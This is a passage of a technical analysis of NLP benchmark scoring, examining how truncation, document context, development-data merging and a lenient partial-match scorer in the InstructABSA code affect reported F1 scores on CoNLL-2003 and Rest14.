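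The BiLLM model card reports an F1 of 92.84 after five epochs and 93.19 after ten. This 0.35-point gain from longer training covers only a small part of the 2.4-point gap. The comparison is imperfect because a run planned for five epochs would have reduced the learning rate faster.

The cut can't plausibly explain the whole gap, though LS-unLLaMA could still have benefited from it if its scorer dropped many difficult names beyond the cut. If a model had an F1 of 0.908 on the full test set and 0.80 on the names beyond the cut, about 18% of all names, or more than 1,000, would have to lie beyond the cut for its score on the rest to reach 0.932. That is very unlikely because the sentences average only 13 words.

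The effect of the 64-token limit is therefore unknown and could be close to zero. A few dozen names beyond the cut would matter for a 0.25-point lead, but not for the difference between LS-unLLaMA and the models of Dukić and Šnajder.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A researcher could settle the question by training one version of the model on cut sentences and another on whole sentences, with every other setting unchanged. Both versions would use a batch size small enough for the longest whole sentences to fit into memory. Testing each version on both cut and whole sentences would then separate the effect of cutting the training data from the effect of cutting the test data, which a single F1 score combines.

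| Comparison | Kept the same | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tail dropped or counted as missed | Model and predictions | Scoring rule |
| Test sentences cut or whole, scored only on names before the cut | Model and reference names | Missing context |
| Training sentences cut or whole | Whole test sentences | Missing training data |

Comparing scoring rules takes the least work because it requires only one set of predictions. Comparing test inputs also requires no additional training, but the comparison should exclude names that the 64-token cut splits, or count them separately, because the cut would change their reference spans.

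Only the effect on training has to be measured with new models, and random variation between runs could easily hide it. Kukić and colleagues report a margin of ±0.24 points over five runs for their Mistral model without a mask, which they call a 95% confidence interval in one table and a standard deviation in another. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a point would take many more than five runs. Using the same random seeds for both versions might help somewhat, because each pair of models would start from the same adapters.

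The researcher should also report how many test sentences run past 64 tokens and how many names fall after that point. If only ten names are affected, counting them as missed can't lower the score by more than about 0.1 points, and the training runs would hardly be worth doing. A separate score for the long sentences would show whether the cut causes serious errors in a few sentences, which an average over all 3,453 would hide.

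### Longer texts and overlapping windows

CoNLL-2003 is a mild test of truncation because its sentences are short. On SciREX, a dataset of full-length scientific papers, an NER model designed for long texts gained about one point of F1 when its maximum input rose from 512 to 5,120 tokens. Even 512 is eight times the limit in the LS-unLLaMA code. The gain on long papers can't be carried over to single sentences, but it shows that input limits can affect scores as much as differences between competing models do.

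A program can process a long text in overlapping windows instead of discarding the end, so that the model processes every token at least once. The tagging tool described in *bert ner README* has an "overlap" option for inputs that exceed the model's maximum length. For example, with windows of 512 tokens and an overlap of 128, a text of 1,000 tokens would need three windows, covering tokens 1 to 512, 385 to 896, and 769 to 1,000.

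But the model processes the 256 tokens in the two overlaps twice, and its predictions may differ. If one window ends after "Bank of", the model may mark those two words as an organisation, then mark the full "Bank of England" in the next window. The program needs a rule for merging the two results. Keeping both spans gives one true positive and one false positive. Keeping only the earlier window's prediction gives a false positive and a false negative.

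Suppose the overlaps in a test set contain 100 names. Each window's predictions for these regions contain 100 spans, 85 of them correct. The two sets of predictions share 80 correct spans and 5 wrong ones.

| Merging rule | Predicted | Correct | F1 in the overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the earlier window's spans | 100 | 85 | 0.850 |
| Keep spans found in either window | 115 | 90 | 0.837 |
| Keep only spans found in both | 85 | 80 | 0.865 |

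The three rules differ by up to 2.8 points on the same model output. The effect on the whole test set depends on the share of text that lies in overlaps, which is about a quarter here and would rise with a larger overlap.

A sensible alternative is to take each token's label from the window in which the token is farther from the nearest edge. With an overlap of 128 tokens, every token has at least 64 tokens of context on each side, except near the beginning and end of the text. The program still has to handle names that cross the point where it switches windows, because joining labels from two windows can create an I with no B before it, and the score then depends again on the scorer's repair rule.

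Scoring the windows separately avoids merging but changes the test set. A name in an overlap appears in two windows, so it counts twice in the reference. If 100 of 1,000 names fall in overlaps, the scorer counts 1,100. Windows without overlap avoid this but can divide names, as happened when MasakhaNER split long sentences. A paper that uses windows therefore needs to report their length, their overlap and the merging rule, even though it discards no text.

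## Training data and context behind the top CoNLL-2003 scores

The LS-unLLaMA code discards part of long sentences. In contrast, the systems with the two highest scores in Dukić and Šnajder's list, 0.946 and 0.941, also read text from outside the sentence. Both systems' papers disclose this, but Dukić and Šnajder don't mention it when they compare the scores. They point instead to a difference in training data, writing that the 0.946 system trained on the merged training and development (validation) sets. The evidence for the merge is weak, and the surrounding text probably matters more.

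### What surrounding text adds

CoNLL-2003 consists of whole news articles, so a model can read the sentences around the one it has to label. Schweter and Akbik (2020), in *FLERT*, give the example "I love Paris", where the next sentence begins "The city is" and makes it clear that Paris is not a person. Reading this extra context doesn't change the reference annotation or the formula for F1, and the scorer still counts each name once.

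Luoma and Pyysalo (2020), in *Exploring Cross-sentence Contexts for Named Entity Recognition with BERT*, measured the effect of cross-sentence context on BERT-large, the larger of the two original BERT models. One version took a single sentence at a time as input, in both training and testing. The other took a window of 512 word pieces that began with the same sentence and continued with the sentences that followed it in the article. F1 rose from 91.70 to 93.44 with the added context, a gain equivalent to about 98 names in the test set.

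Schweter and Akbik added only 64 word pieces on each side of the sentence. They tested XLM-R both by fine-tuning the whole model and by leaving it unchanged and training a separate tagger on its output. *Automated Concatenation of Embeddings for Structured Prediction* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the paper on the 0.946 system, reports a third measurement.

| Model | Single sentences | With surrounding text | Gain |
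|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 91.70 | 93.44 | 1.74 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 92.79 | 93.64 | 0.85 |
| XLM-R, unchanged, with a separate tagger | 91.83 | 93.12 | 1.29 |
| Wang and colleagues, all embeddings | 93.3 | 94.0 | 0.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, selected embeddings | 93.6 | 94.6 | 1.0 |

In Schweter and Akbik's experiments, organisations and persons gained about 1.2 points each, locations 0.4 and miscellaneous names 0.2. Organisations and persons may have gained more because news stories often give a full name once and a shorter form afterwards. The order of sentences within an article seems to matter little, since Luoma and Pyysalo saw no significant drop when they shuffled them in a preliminary test.

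The gain from context varies with the model and the data, so readers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. On the Spanish CoNLL data, which have no article boundaries, adding the following sentences as context lowered Luoma and Pyysalo's score from 87.66 to 87.06. Even within English, the fine-tuned XLM-R gained 0.18 points on the development set and 0.85 on the test set. The development articles come from the same weeks as the training articles, so more of their names may already have appeared in the training data.

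### BERT's scores in other papers' tables

The 2018 BERT paper reports CoNLL-2003 scores of 92.4 for the base model and 92.8 for the large one, each averaged over five runs. The input included "the maximal document context provided by the data", but the paper doesn't explain how the inputs were built. Luoma and Pyysalo note that some later implementers struggled to reproduce the results.

Their single-sentence score for BERT-large, 91.70, is 1.1 points below the published 92.8, even though they used a later release of the model with a revised pre-training method. With context, their score is 0.6 points above the published one. Someone who fine-tunes BERT on single sentences and gets less than 92 may therefore not have made a mistake.

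Li and colleagues copied BERT's CoNLL-2003 scores of 92.4 and 92.8 into the table that presents LS-unLLaMA. They credit the BERT paper with a symbol, but neither the table nor the text mentions that BERT used document context.

| Model | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 92.40 (copied) | 88.88 (copied) |
| RoBERTa-base | 92.13 | 91.55 |
| BERT-large | 92.80 (copied) | 89.27 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.59 | 91.72 |
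| LS-unLLaMA | 93.19 | 92.10 |

RoBERTa beats BERT by about 2.5 points on OntoNotes but loses to it on CoNLL-2003. A difference in context could explain the reversal. Li and colleagues' example counts match the sentence counts of CoNLL-2003, so their own runs presumably used single sentences. If 91.70 replaced the 92.80 they copied for BERT-large, RoBERTa-large would lead BERT-large by 0.9 points on CoNLL-2003 too, and the lead of their own model, LS-unLLaMA, over BERT-large would grow from 0.4 points to 1.5.

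### The 0.941 system

*Autoregressive Structured Prediction with Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports the 0.941. Its model copies the text word by word and inserts brackets around the names. It also matches each closing bracket to an opening bracket and labels the type of name. The program removes unmatched brackets.

Liu and colleagues state in an appendix that they fed the model whole articles. They used the same training, development and test split as earlier work and don't mention adding development data to the training set. They don't report a score with single sentences as input, so the effect of context is unknown.

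Model size clearly contributed to the score. The version with 220 million parameters scored 91.8, the one with 770 million scored 92.8, and the one with three billion scored 94.1. The same results table lists BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, at 92.8. Both systems had document context, so this comparison is fairer than the one in the LS-unLLaMA paper, but the model that leads by 1.3 points is nearly nine times as large as BERT-large.

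The abstract calls the result a new state of the art, but the body of the paper limits this claim to systems without data augmentation or ensembling (combining several models' predictions). The table omits the 94.6 that Wang and colleagues had already published. Their system combines several language models, but they distinguish it from an ensemble because it joins the models' representations of each word before making a prediction. The best competitor in the table scores 94.0, so the paper's lead over it is about six names.

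### The 0.946 system and the development data

Different language models represent the same word with different lists of numbers, called embeddings, and a tagger can use several of these joined end to end. Using all of them isn't always best, so Wang and colleagues use a program to search for a good combination. The program picks a set of embeddings, trains the tagger with them, checks its score on the development set and uses that score to guide its next choice. After 30 rounds, the researchers keep the tagger with the highest development score.

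This procedure is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system trained on the merged sets. A tagger that had already seen the development sentences and their labels would score very well on them with almost any embeddings, so those scores would barely help the search choose between embeddings. According to an appendix, the reported test scores also belong to the models with the highest development scores. The claim may come from the main results table, which has a symbol for models trained on both sets. But the description of the method suggests that the system used the development data for selection and not for training. The paper doesn't report separate scores with and without a merge.

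Other researchers have measured how much merging the development set into the training data adds to the score. Luoma and Pyysalo trained their models with and without the merge because earlier studies differed on this point, and Schweter and Akbik did the same for their best set-up.

| Model | Training set only | With development set | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, single sentences | 91.70 | 91.94 | 0.24 |
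| BERT-large, following sentences | 93.44 | 93.74 | 0.30 |
| BERT-large, vote over several windows | 93.42 | 93.57 | 0.15 |
| XLM-R, surrounding text | 93.64 | 93.96 | 0.32 |

Merging the development set into the training set adds 5,942 names to the original 23,499, a quarter more, but raises English scores by at most a third of a point. Some of that gain may be chance, since Luoma and Pyysalo's merged scores have standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.33. Even if Dukić and Šnajder are right about the merge, subtracting a third of a point would leave the 0.946 system at about 0.943, still ahead of 0.941. The gains on German were larger, between 1.2 and 2.0 points.

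Training on the development set is legitimate if the test set stays unseen, but it departs from the original procedure. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder describe tuning a system on the development data and then training it on the training data alone. Merging the two sets also leaves no labeled data for deciding when to stop training, so Schweter and Akbik used a fixed schedule and kept the model from the end of training.

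A difference of 0.3 points can decide which system holds a record. Luoma and Pyysalo claimed a new best English result of 93.74 after adding the development data to their training data. The previous best was 93.5, and they scored 93.44 without the added data. They reported both scores side by side and acknowledged that the added data had helped.

Wang and colleagues then copied the 93.7 from Luoma and Pyysalo's BERT model into a table about document context, without noting the training data. Their own system scored 93.6 on single sentences, so it appears to trail the BERT model slightly. It would have been slightly ahead of the 93.4 that BERT reached with the training set alone.

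### The top scores on single sentences

The table compares the three scores in Dukić and Šnajder's list with BERT-large.

| System | Published score | Input | Score on single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 94.6 | Sentence with document context | 93.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 94.1 | Whole article | Not reported |
| LS-unLLaMA | 93.19 | Sentence, cut at 64 tokens | 93.19 |
| BERT-large | 92.8 | Sentence with document context | 91.70 (Luoma and Pyysalo) |

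Wang and colleagues' lead over LS-unLLaMA shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.4 when both models take single sentences as input. Context therefore accounts for most of the gap, far more than a merge plausibly could. The remaining 0.4 points could come from the models or from other settings, including an unstated repair rule in the scorer.

The more useful comparison depends on the application. A program that processes news articles has the surrounding text available, so a system that uses it well deserves the higher score. Search queries and short messages may have no surrounding text, so the single-sentence score is the better guide for them. Wang and colleagues say they report both scores for this reason.

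### Why the sentence counts differ

The organisers' sentence counts for CoNLL-2003 probably include one boundary line per article. Li and colleagues report the same training and test counts as the organisers, while Dukić and Šnajder report lower counts.

| Part | Organisers' count | Dukić and Šnajder's count | Difference | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14,987 | 14,041 | 946 | 946 |
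| Development | 3,466 | 3,250 | 216 | 216 |
| Test | 3,684 | 3,453 | 231 | 231 |

The data files separate articles with a line that contains the marker "-DOCSTART-", followed by a blank line. A program that splits sentences at blank lines will count each marker as a sentence. The documentation of AllenNLP, a software library for NLP research, describes a dataset reader that treats the markers as dividers instead.

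Token counts support this explanation. The Stanford NLP Group lists 51,578 tokens for the development set and 46,666 for the test set, which are 216 and 231 more than the organisers' figures. The Stanford counts therefore seem to include one marker per article as a token. The organisers appear to have counted the markers as sentences but not as tokens.

A document-boundary marker has the label O, so including it can change span F1 only if a model labels it as a name. The markers matter more for systems that use context, because without them a context window can run from one article into an unrelated one. Two papers that both report "document context" may therefore have used different input text if one used a copy of the data without the markers.

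### Scores in 2026

The record in 2026 is hard to determine. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists what appears to be the same English benchmark under four names. The best score is 94.6 under two names, 96.77 under the third and 98.31 under the fourth. Its overview gives only dataset names and scores, not the context or training data used.

The two higher numbers need checking before anyone treats them as records. A score of 96.77 would be ordinary on the development set, where Schweter and Akbik's fine-tuned XLM-R models scored between 96.6 and 97.0 in 2020. The 98.31 could be a word-level score that includes correct O labels. Researchers have also published corrected versions of the dataset, and scores on those aren't comparable with scores on the original labels.

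Recent results can still look weaker than they are. In 2026, Kukić and colleagues reported 93.69 for a Mistral model that reads single sentences. This is almost a point below 94.6, but about the same as the 93.6 that Wang and colleagues' system reached on single sentences in 2020.

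## InstructABSA and partial matches in aspect extraction

Systems compared on Rest14 may define a correct answer differently. InstructABSA, which generates aspect terms as text, has a reported F1 of 92.76 on plain aspect term extraction, more than five points above the best earlier result in its paper. A scoring function in a public copy of the model's code accepts partial matches and gives credit for recognizing sentences without aspect terms. It is unconfirmed whether this function produced the 92.76, but accepting partial matches can raise a score.

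### The model and its reported score

In *InstructABSA*, Scaria, Gupta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Tk-Instruct on the Rest14 training sentences for four epochs, putting instructions and worked examples before each sentence. Tk-Instruct is a 200-million-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to follow written instructions. It is based on T5, which takes text as input and produces text as output.

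One of the examples is "Great food, good size menu, great service, and an unpretentious setting." The correct output is "food, menu, service, setting". InstructABSA-1 has two examples, both from positive reviews, and InstructABSA-2 adds two negative and two neutral ones. The instructions tell the model to write "noaspectterm" if a sentence has no aspect terms, which is true of 1,020 of the 3,041 training sentences and 194 of the 800 test sentences.

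| System | F1 on Rest14 |
|---|---|
| GPT2med | 75.94 |
| GRACE | 85.45 |
| BARTABSA | 87.07 |
| InstructABSA-2 | 92.10 |
| InstructABSA-1 | 92.76 |

In the first version of the paper, Scaria and colleagues left out BARTABSA and claimed a gain of 7.31 points over GRACE. In the version published at the 2024 NAACL conference, they claimed a gain of 5.69 points over BARTABSA.

The paper says it uses F1, following two earlier papers, but it doesn't define what counts as a correct term or explain how the placeholder is scored. Most readers would assume exact matching, the convention for the task. The earlier best score probably does use exact matching. *Let's Rectify Step by Step* (2024) adopts its micro F1 from the BARTABSA paper and counts a term only if its boundaries match the reference exactly.

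### The scoring function

The function in the copied code receives two strings for each sentence, the reference terms and the model's output. It works as follows:

1. It splits both strings into lists wherever a comma and a space occur.
2. It adds the lengths of the two lists to running totals of output items and reference items.
3. It takes each reference item in turn and compares it with the output items.
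4. If either string contains the other, it adds one to the true positives and moves on to the next reference item.
5. After the last sentence, it calculates precision, recall and F1 from these totals.

The function departs from exact matching in the fourth step. The code handles the placeholder like a real term, so a sentence without aspects adds one item to the reference total and can add a true positive.

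Suppose a test set has only these four sentences:

| Reference | Output | Copied function | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| service | friendly service | Correct | Wrong |
| spicy tuna roll | tuna | Correct | Wrong |
| noaspectterm | noaspectterm | Correct | Correct |
| waiters, food | food | 1 of 2 found | 1 of 2 found |

The function finds four of the five reference items and counts four output items. Precision is therefore 1.00, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.89. Exact matching and leaving out the placeholder each lower the score:

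| Matching rule | Placeholder | Correct | Output items | Reference items | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | Counted | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Partial | Left out | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Exact | Counted | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Exact | Left out | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.29 |

Most of the difference comes from partial matching, because two of the model's three real terms have the wrong boundaries. A model with fewer boundary errors would gain less from it.

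The placeholder raises F1 whenever the model is better at recognizing sentences without terms than at finding terms. It also gives a positive score to a model that finds no terms, which would score 0 under the usual definition. If a model wrote "noaspectterm" for every Rest14 sentence, it would get 194 of 800 outputs right, and the reference would contain 1,328 items (1,134 terms and 194 placeholders). F1 would be 2 × 194 / (800 + 1,328), or 0.18. On the laptop reviews from the same competition, where 378 of the 800 test sentences have no term, the same strategy would score 0.41.

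### Matches inside words and scores above 1

The function compares characters, not words, so an output of "rice" matches the reference "price", and "tea" matches "steak". Such false matches are probably rare in real output, because a fine-tuned model mostly copies terms from the sentence.

A more likely problem is that one output item can match several reference items. Suppose the reference is "wine list, glass of wine" and the model outputs only "wine". Both reference items contain "wine", so the function counts two true positives but only one output item. Precision is 2 / 1 = 2.00, recall is 1.00, and F1 is 1.33. A valid precision can't exceed 1, but on a full test set, errors elsewhere would keep overall precision below 1 and hide the problem.

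The same thing happens when a reviewer mentions the food twice, because a single "food" in the output matches both of Rest14's entries. The model gets no extra credit in the reverse case, when two output items match one reference term. If the reference is "tuna roll" and the model writes "tuna, roll", the function counts one true positive and two output items, so precision is 0.50.

An empty output matches every reference item, because Python treats an empty string as part of every other string. Splitting an empty string produces a list with one empty item, which the function counts as one output. If a model wrote nothing for any of the 800 Rest14 sentences, the function would count all 1,328 reference items as found. Recall would be 1.00, precision 1.66 and F1 1.25. InstructABSA learns to write the placeholder when it finds no terms, so it may never produce empty outputs. Empty outputs could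 still raise the score of a different model evaluated with the same function.

The function is a little stricter when the output includes sentiment. In a pair such as "food:positive", the polarity comes directly after the term, so the output can match with extra or missing words only at the start of the term. "Tuna roll:positive" matches "spicy tuna roll:positive", but "spicy tuna:positive" doesn't.

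A separate branch of the code scores triplets, which consist of an aspect, the words that express the opinion, and the polarity. The line that should read the predicted polarity mistakenly reads the reference polarity, so the next check compares the reference with itself. An output with the right words and the wrong polarity therefore counts as correct. Scaria and colleagues don't claim a record on triplets, where their best Rest14 score is 71.17, below another system's 75.52.

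### Whether this function produced the 92.76

This copy of the function is not in the team's own repository. It is unconfirmed whether that repository has the same function or whether the function produced the published table, and it is unclear whether Scaria and colleagues have responded to questions about it. The paper's prompts and the project's data format do confirm the placeholder, which is stored in the data as a term with the polarity "none".

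The recall figures in the first version of the paper allow a partial check. Scaria and colleagues report recall of 90.98, 90.75 and 90.30 for three models on Rest14. If each figure came from a single run, the gap of 0.23 points between the first two would have to correspond to a whole number of terms. But with 1,134 terms in the reference, a difference of two terms is 0.18 points and a difference of three is 0.26, so neither matches the gap.

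With 1,330 reference items, three items equal 0.23 points, and 1,210, 1,207 and 1,201 correct items reproduce all three figures. Rest14 has almost that many reference items, 1,328, when each sentence without a term adds a placeholder. The other two could come from terms that contain a comma, since the function would split them.

This points to placeholder scoring but doesn't prove it. The paper describes its results as averages over five runs, and an average can fall between the values that a single run allows. The laptop figures also don't fit placeholder scoring. That test set has 654 terms and 378 sentences without one, or 1,032 items, and no total near 1,032 reproduces the reported recalls of 88.56 and 89.01 from single runs. The check also can't show whether partial matches counted.

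If the function did produce the score, the placeholder alone can't explain InstructABSA's lead over BARTABSA. Precision was 94.60 and recall 90.98, which means about 1,208 correct items out of 1,277 output. If the model got all 194 placeholders right, removing them leaves 1,014 correct terms, 1,083 output terms and 1,134 reference terms, for an F1 of 91.5. If it got fewer right, more of the 1,208 would be real terms and the F1 would be higher. The placeholder therefore adds at most about 1.3 points, and without it InstructABSA would still lead by more than four.

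Partial matches could explain the rest. F1 would fall to BARTABSA's 87.07 if about 49 of the 1,014 terms counted as correct, or about one in twenty, had the wrong boundaries. That rate is plausible for a dataset whose annotators disagreed about boundaries. But the true number could be much smaller, in which case most of the lead would be real.

The paper's baselines leave the cause of InstructABSA's high score unclear. In the first version, an ordinary T5 model trained with the same kind of instructions scored 92.78 on Rest14, slightly more than InstructABSA-1. If that score is right, the high score doesn't depend on Tk-Instruct and must come from something the two models share, such as the prompts or the scorer. In the later version, T5 with instructions scores only 77.25, and the paper doesn't explain the change.

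The two versions also give different learning rates, 0.0003 and 0.00005, for the same InstructABSA extraction scores, so at least one is presumably wrong.

The later version's comparison of six prompts is also hard to use as evidence. On all four datasets, the fifth prompt's extraction score is the average of the fourth's and sixth's, to within rounding. On Rest14, for example, the fourth, fifth and sixth prompts score 87.78, 86.00 and 84.21. Separately trained models would rarely produce such even spacing, and the paper doesn't comment on it.

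Nobody seems to have published an exact-match score for the original outputs, which would show how much the scoring rule affected the reported result. The team has released an extraction model, so others could run it on the 800 test sentences and score the output with both exact and partial matching. That model was trained on restaurant and laptop reviews together, a set-up for which the paper reports 93.55 on Rest14, so the test would measure the effect of the scoring rule on a model closely related to the one that scored 92.76.

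### How leaderboards list the result

Leaderboards present InstructABSA's scores as directly comparable with those of other systems. Wizwand's *Aspect Term Extraction on Rest SemEval 2014 (test)* ranks InstructABSA's two versions first and second, with 92.76 and 92.1, followed by IT-RER-ABSA (90.72), BARTABSA (87.07) and GRACE (85.45). It describes the metric only as "F1 Score".

HyperAI's *Aspect Based Sentiment Analysis On Semeval 7* also lists the 92.76, above SyMux (84.45) and BERT-PT (77.97). BERT-PT dates from 2019, but its score is six points below that of the team that won the restaurant part of the 2014 competition. The column therefore probably mixes test sets or tasks, and possibly matching rules.

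A researcher who scores a new system by exact match has to compare it with the record of 92.76 on both sites. A system with an exact-match F1 of 89 would be two points better than BARTABSA but would still appear almost four points behind the record.

### The case against exact matching

Exact matching is still not necessarily the best measure of how useful a system is. If a model writes "friendly service" where the reference has "service", a restaurant owner learns the same thing from either answer, but exact matching gives the model a lower score than if it had written nothing.

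Even the InstructABSA prompts are inconsistent about aspect boundaries. The extraction and sentiment classification prompts share an example sentence about an unfinished drink, but the aspect is "glass of wine" in the first and "a glass of wine" in the second. Under exact matching, a model that learned from one example would fail a test based on the other.

In *Evaluating Span Extraction in Generative Paradigm* (2024), a position paper, Yang and Cho argue that generative models make this problem more pressing because they can phrase their answers freely, whereas sequence labeling models can only mark words in the sentence. The paper compares exact matching with partial matching and other text similarity measures, and suggests how evaluation should develop. It argues from examples and doesn't measure how much each rule changes published scores.

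One remedy is to keep exact matching but accept several answers. *Single Ground Truth Is Not Enough* (2024) uses a language model to add alternatives to each reference term. The method, called Zoom In-N-Out, has three steps, which the paper illustrates with the opinion term "n't worth":

- **Zoom in:** The model looks for variants and meaningful parts of the term, such as "not worth" and "worth".
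- **Zoom out:** It adds neighboring words from the sentence, which gives "n't worth waiting", "not worth waiting" and "worth waiting".
- **Judge:** It checks each candidate against four criteria and discards any that fails one of them.

The program does this separately for aspect terms and opinion terms and then combines the results. A system's answer counts as correct if it exactly matches any accepted combination. The judging step matters because some candidates, such as "worth" and "worth waiting", drop the negation and reverse the reviewer's opinion.

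The expanded test sets agreed better with human judgments than the original ones, by up to 10 percentage points in Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two rankings order the same items. The paper also finds that single-answer test sets understate what large language models can do. Because a language model writes the alternatives, the lists may favor systems that phrase things in a similar way.

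Accepting several answers is still far stricter than the function in the InstructABSA code. For "spicy tuna roll", a careful list of accepted answers might include "tuna roll" but not "tuna", which could be a different dish. It might also leave out "friendly service" because "friendly" is the opinion, not part of the aspect. With that list, the four sentences would still score 0.29 without the placeholder.

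### Similarity scores and one-to-one pairing

*Data-Efficient Adaptation and a Novel Evaluation Method for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2025) proposes a more flexible rule called FTS-OBP, which combines flexible text similarity matching (FTS) with optimal bipartite pairing (OBP). FTS lets an output differ somewhat from the reference. OBP pairs each output with at most one reference, and each reference with at most one output, so a single "wine" can no longer count as both "wine list" and "glass of wine", and precision can't exceed 1.

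For example, such a rule could divide twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in the two phrases, and accept the pair if the result is at least 0.6. The paper may use a different similarity measure.

| Reference | Output | Similarity | Similarity rule | Copied function | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| service | friendly service | 0.67 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
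| glass of wine | a glass of wine | 0.86 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| spicy tuna roll | tuna | 0.50 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| price | rice | 0.00 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

Without the placeholder, the four sentences from the earlier example would score 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57 under this rule. With a threshold of 0.5, "tuna" would also count, and the score would rise to 0.86. A paper that uses a similarity rule therefore has to report the threshold as well as the measure.

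The pairing method can also affect the score. Suppose the references are "tuna roll" and "roll", and the outputs are "tuna roll" and "tuna". A greedy program that accepts the best pair first matches the two copies of "tuna roll". This leaves "roll" and "tuna", which share no words, so F1 is 0.50. A program that maximizes total similarity pairs the reference "tuna roll" with the output "tuna", and the reference "roll" with the output "tuna roll". Each pair has a similarity of 0.67, for a total of 1.33 instead of 1.00, and F1 rises to 1.00. This replaces an exact match with two partial ones, so the pairing with the highest total similarity isn't always the most sensible.

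According to the 2025 paper, FTS-OBP correlates strongly with traditional metrics. This suggests that the two rules rank systems similarly, but it doesn't make their scores interchangeable. If a flexible rule raised every system's F1 by five points, the correlation would be perfect, but comparing one system's flexible score with other systems' exact-match scores would still give that system five unearned points.

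Reporting both scores avoids this. *Extraction of Atypical Aspects from Customer Reviews* (2023) tests how well language models find unusual features of a business, and gives precision, recall and F1 for both exact and partial matches. It uses greedy one-to-one pairing for the partial matches. Readers can compare the exact score with other work, and the difference between the exact and partial scores shows how many of a model's errors are boundary errors.

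### Mapping generated text back to the sentence

The function in the InstructABSA code compares strings without checking whether the model's answer appears in the review. This is simple, but it loses information about position. In "The food was good, but the food at the bar was cold", an output of "food" doesn't show which mention the model found. The output could also be a word that the reviewer never used.

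To calculate ordinary span F1, a program has to locate each generated term in the sentence. An exact copy is easy to locate if the term occurs only once in the sentence. If it occurs several times, the program needs a rule, such as matching the first "food" in the output to the first one in the sentence. If the model writes "food" only once but the sentence contains it twice, the program can mark one mention as found or both. Marking both raises recall when both mentions are in the reference, but adds a false positive when only one is.

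Mapping fails when the model changes the text. It might correct a misspelled dish name, write "cheeseburger" for "cheeseburgers", or turn "n't worth" into "not worth". The program can then discard the term, keep it as a false positive, or replace it with the most similar words in the sentence. Suppose a test set has 100 reference terms and a model writes 100 terms, of which 85 are correct and 5 can't be located. If replacing those 5 with similar words makes 4 of them correct, the number of correct terms rises from 85 to 89.

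| Treatment of the 5 terms | Correct | Output terms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 85 | 95 | 0.872 |
| Keep them as false positives | 85 | 100 | 0.850 |
| Replace them with similar words | 89 | 100 | 0.890 |

Scores for the same output can thus differ by four points, even though all three use exact matching. Dukić and Šnajder's rule for answers that don't match the input at all is equivalent to discarding the whole answer, so it lowers recall but not precision.

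Some aspects are only implied, so they can't be mapped to words in the text. "We waited an hour for our drinks" is a complaint about the service that doesn't contain the word "service". Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *From Annotation to Adaptation*, study how well language models extract such implicit aspects from synthetic sports feedback. Span F1 is undefined for an aspect with no start or end in the text, so a scorer has to compare the meaning of the answer with the reference. InstructABSA prompts the model for "both implicit and explicit" aspects, but Rest14's annotations cover only terms that appear in the sentence. If the model follows the instruction and writes "service" for the drinks sentence, both exact matching and the copied function count this reasonable answer as an error.

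## Re-running published aspect-based sentiment models

InstructABSA's 92.76 is a score for finding aspect terms, one of three tasks that researchers run on Rest14. Dukić and Šnajder cite it as 0.928. They also cite a macro F1 of 0.863 for the second task, judging the polarity of given terms, from Yang, Zeng and Li's *Modeling Aspect Sentiment Coherency via Local Sentiment Aggregation* (2021). Dukić and Šnajder's own experiments are on the third task, which combines the other two. Their best score is 0.733, from a version of Mistral 7B that writes its answers as text.

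| Task on Rest14 | The model receives | The model returns | Score | Type of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Sentence | Terms | 0.928 | F1, matching rule not stated |
| Polarity | Sentence and terms | A polarity for each term | 0.863 | Macro F1 over polarities |
| Joint | Sentence | Terms with polarities | 0.733 | Micro F1 over exact spans |

Scores for extracting aspect terms can't be ranked against scores for the joint task of extracting terms and assigning their polarity. Joint F1 equals the extraction F1 multiplied by the share of correctly located terms that also have the right polarity, so it can't be higher than the extraction F1. *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (Lebmeier, 2021), a master's thesis that reran six models, gives both scores for a system called GRACE. On Rest14, GRACE scored 88.4 for finding the terms and 77.9 when the polarity also had to be right.

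In the polarity task, the model is given the aspect terms, so it can't miss one or get its boundaries wrong. The usual test set has 728 positive, 196 negative and 196 neutral terms, so a program that calls every term positive is right 65% of the time, although its macro F1 is only 26%. The model that Dukić and Šnajder cite has a macro F1 of 86.26% and an accuracy of 90.86%. Accuracy is the same as micro F1 here, so the choice of average changes the score by 4.6 points. Later papers can confuse the two numbers. For example, *Instruct-DeBERTa* (2024) quotes the 90.86% as an F1 score.

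The usual test set for polarity also leaves out the 14 terms labeled "conflict". Including them would lower the accuracy of a model that never predicts this label by about one point. But the model's F1 for conflict would be 0, and that score would make up a quarter of the macro average, so a macro F1 of 86.26 would fall to 65 or less.

### Preparing Rest14

The 13 terms that Dukić and Šnajder dropped can have changed their score only slightly. If all 13 were in the test set and the scorer had counted them as missed, the score would fall from 0.733 to about 0.729. The real effect is probably smaller, since three quarters of the terms are in the training set.

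The model that scored 0.733 on the Rest14 test set scored only 0.646 on their validation set of 304 randomly chosen training sentences. Rest14 was the only one of their four datasets where test scores were higher than validation scores, and they suggest the random sampling as a possible reason. Someone who draws a different sample will train on slightly different data and may get a quite different validation score.

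Lebmeier removed all sentences without aspect terms and all terms labeled "conflict", which left 600 of the 800 test sentences. This makes no difference to a model that only classifies the sentiment of given terms, but in the joint task a system could have marked false terms in the 200 removed sentences. If GRACE had marked one false term in each of 40 of them, its joint score would have been about 76.5 instead of 77.9.

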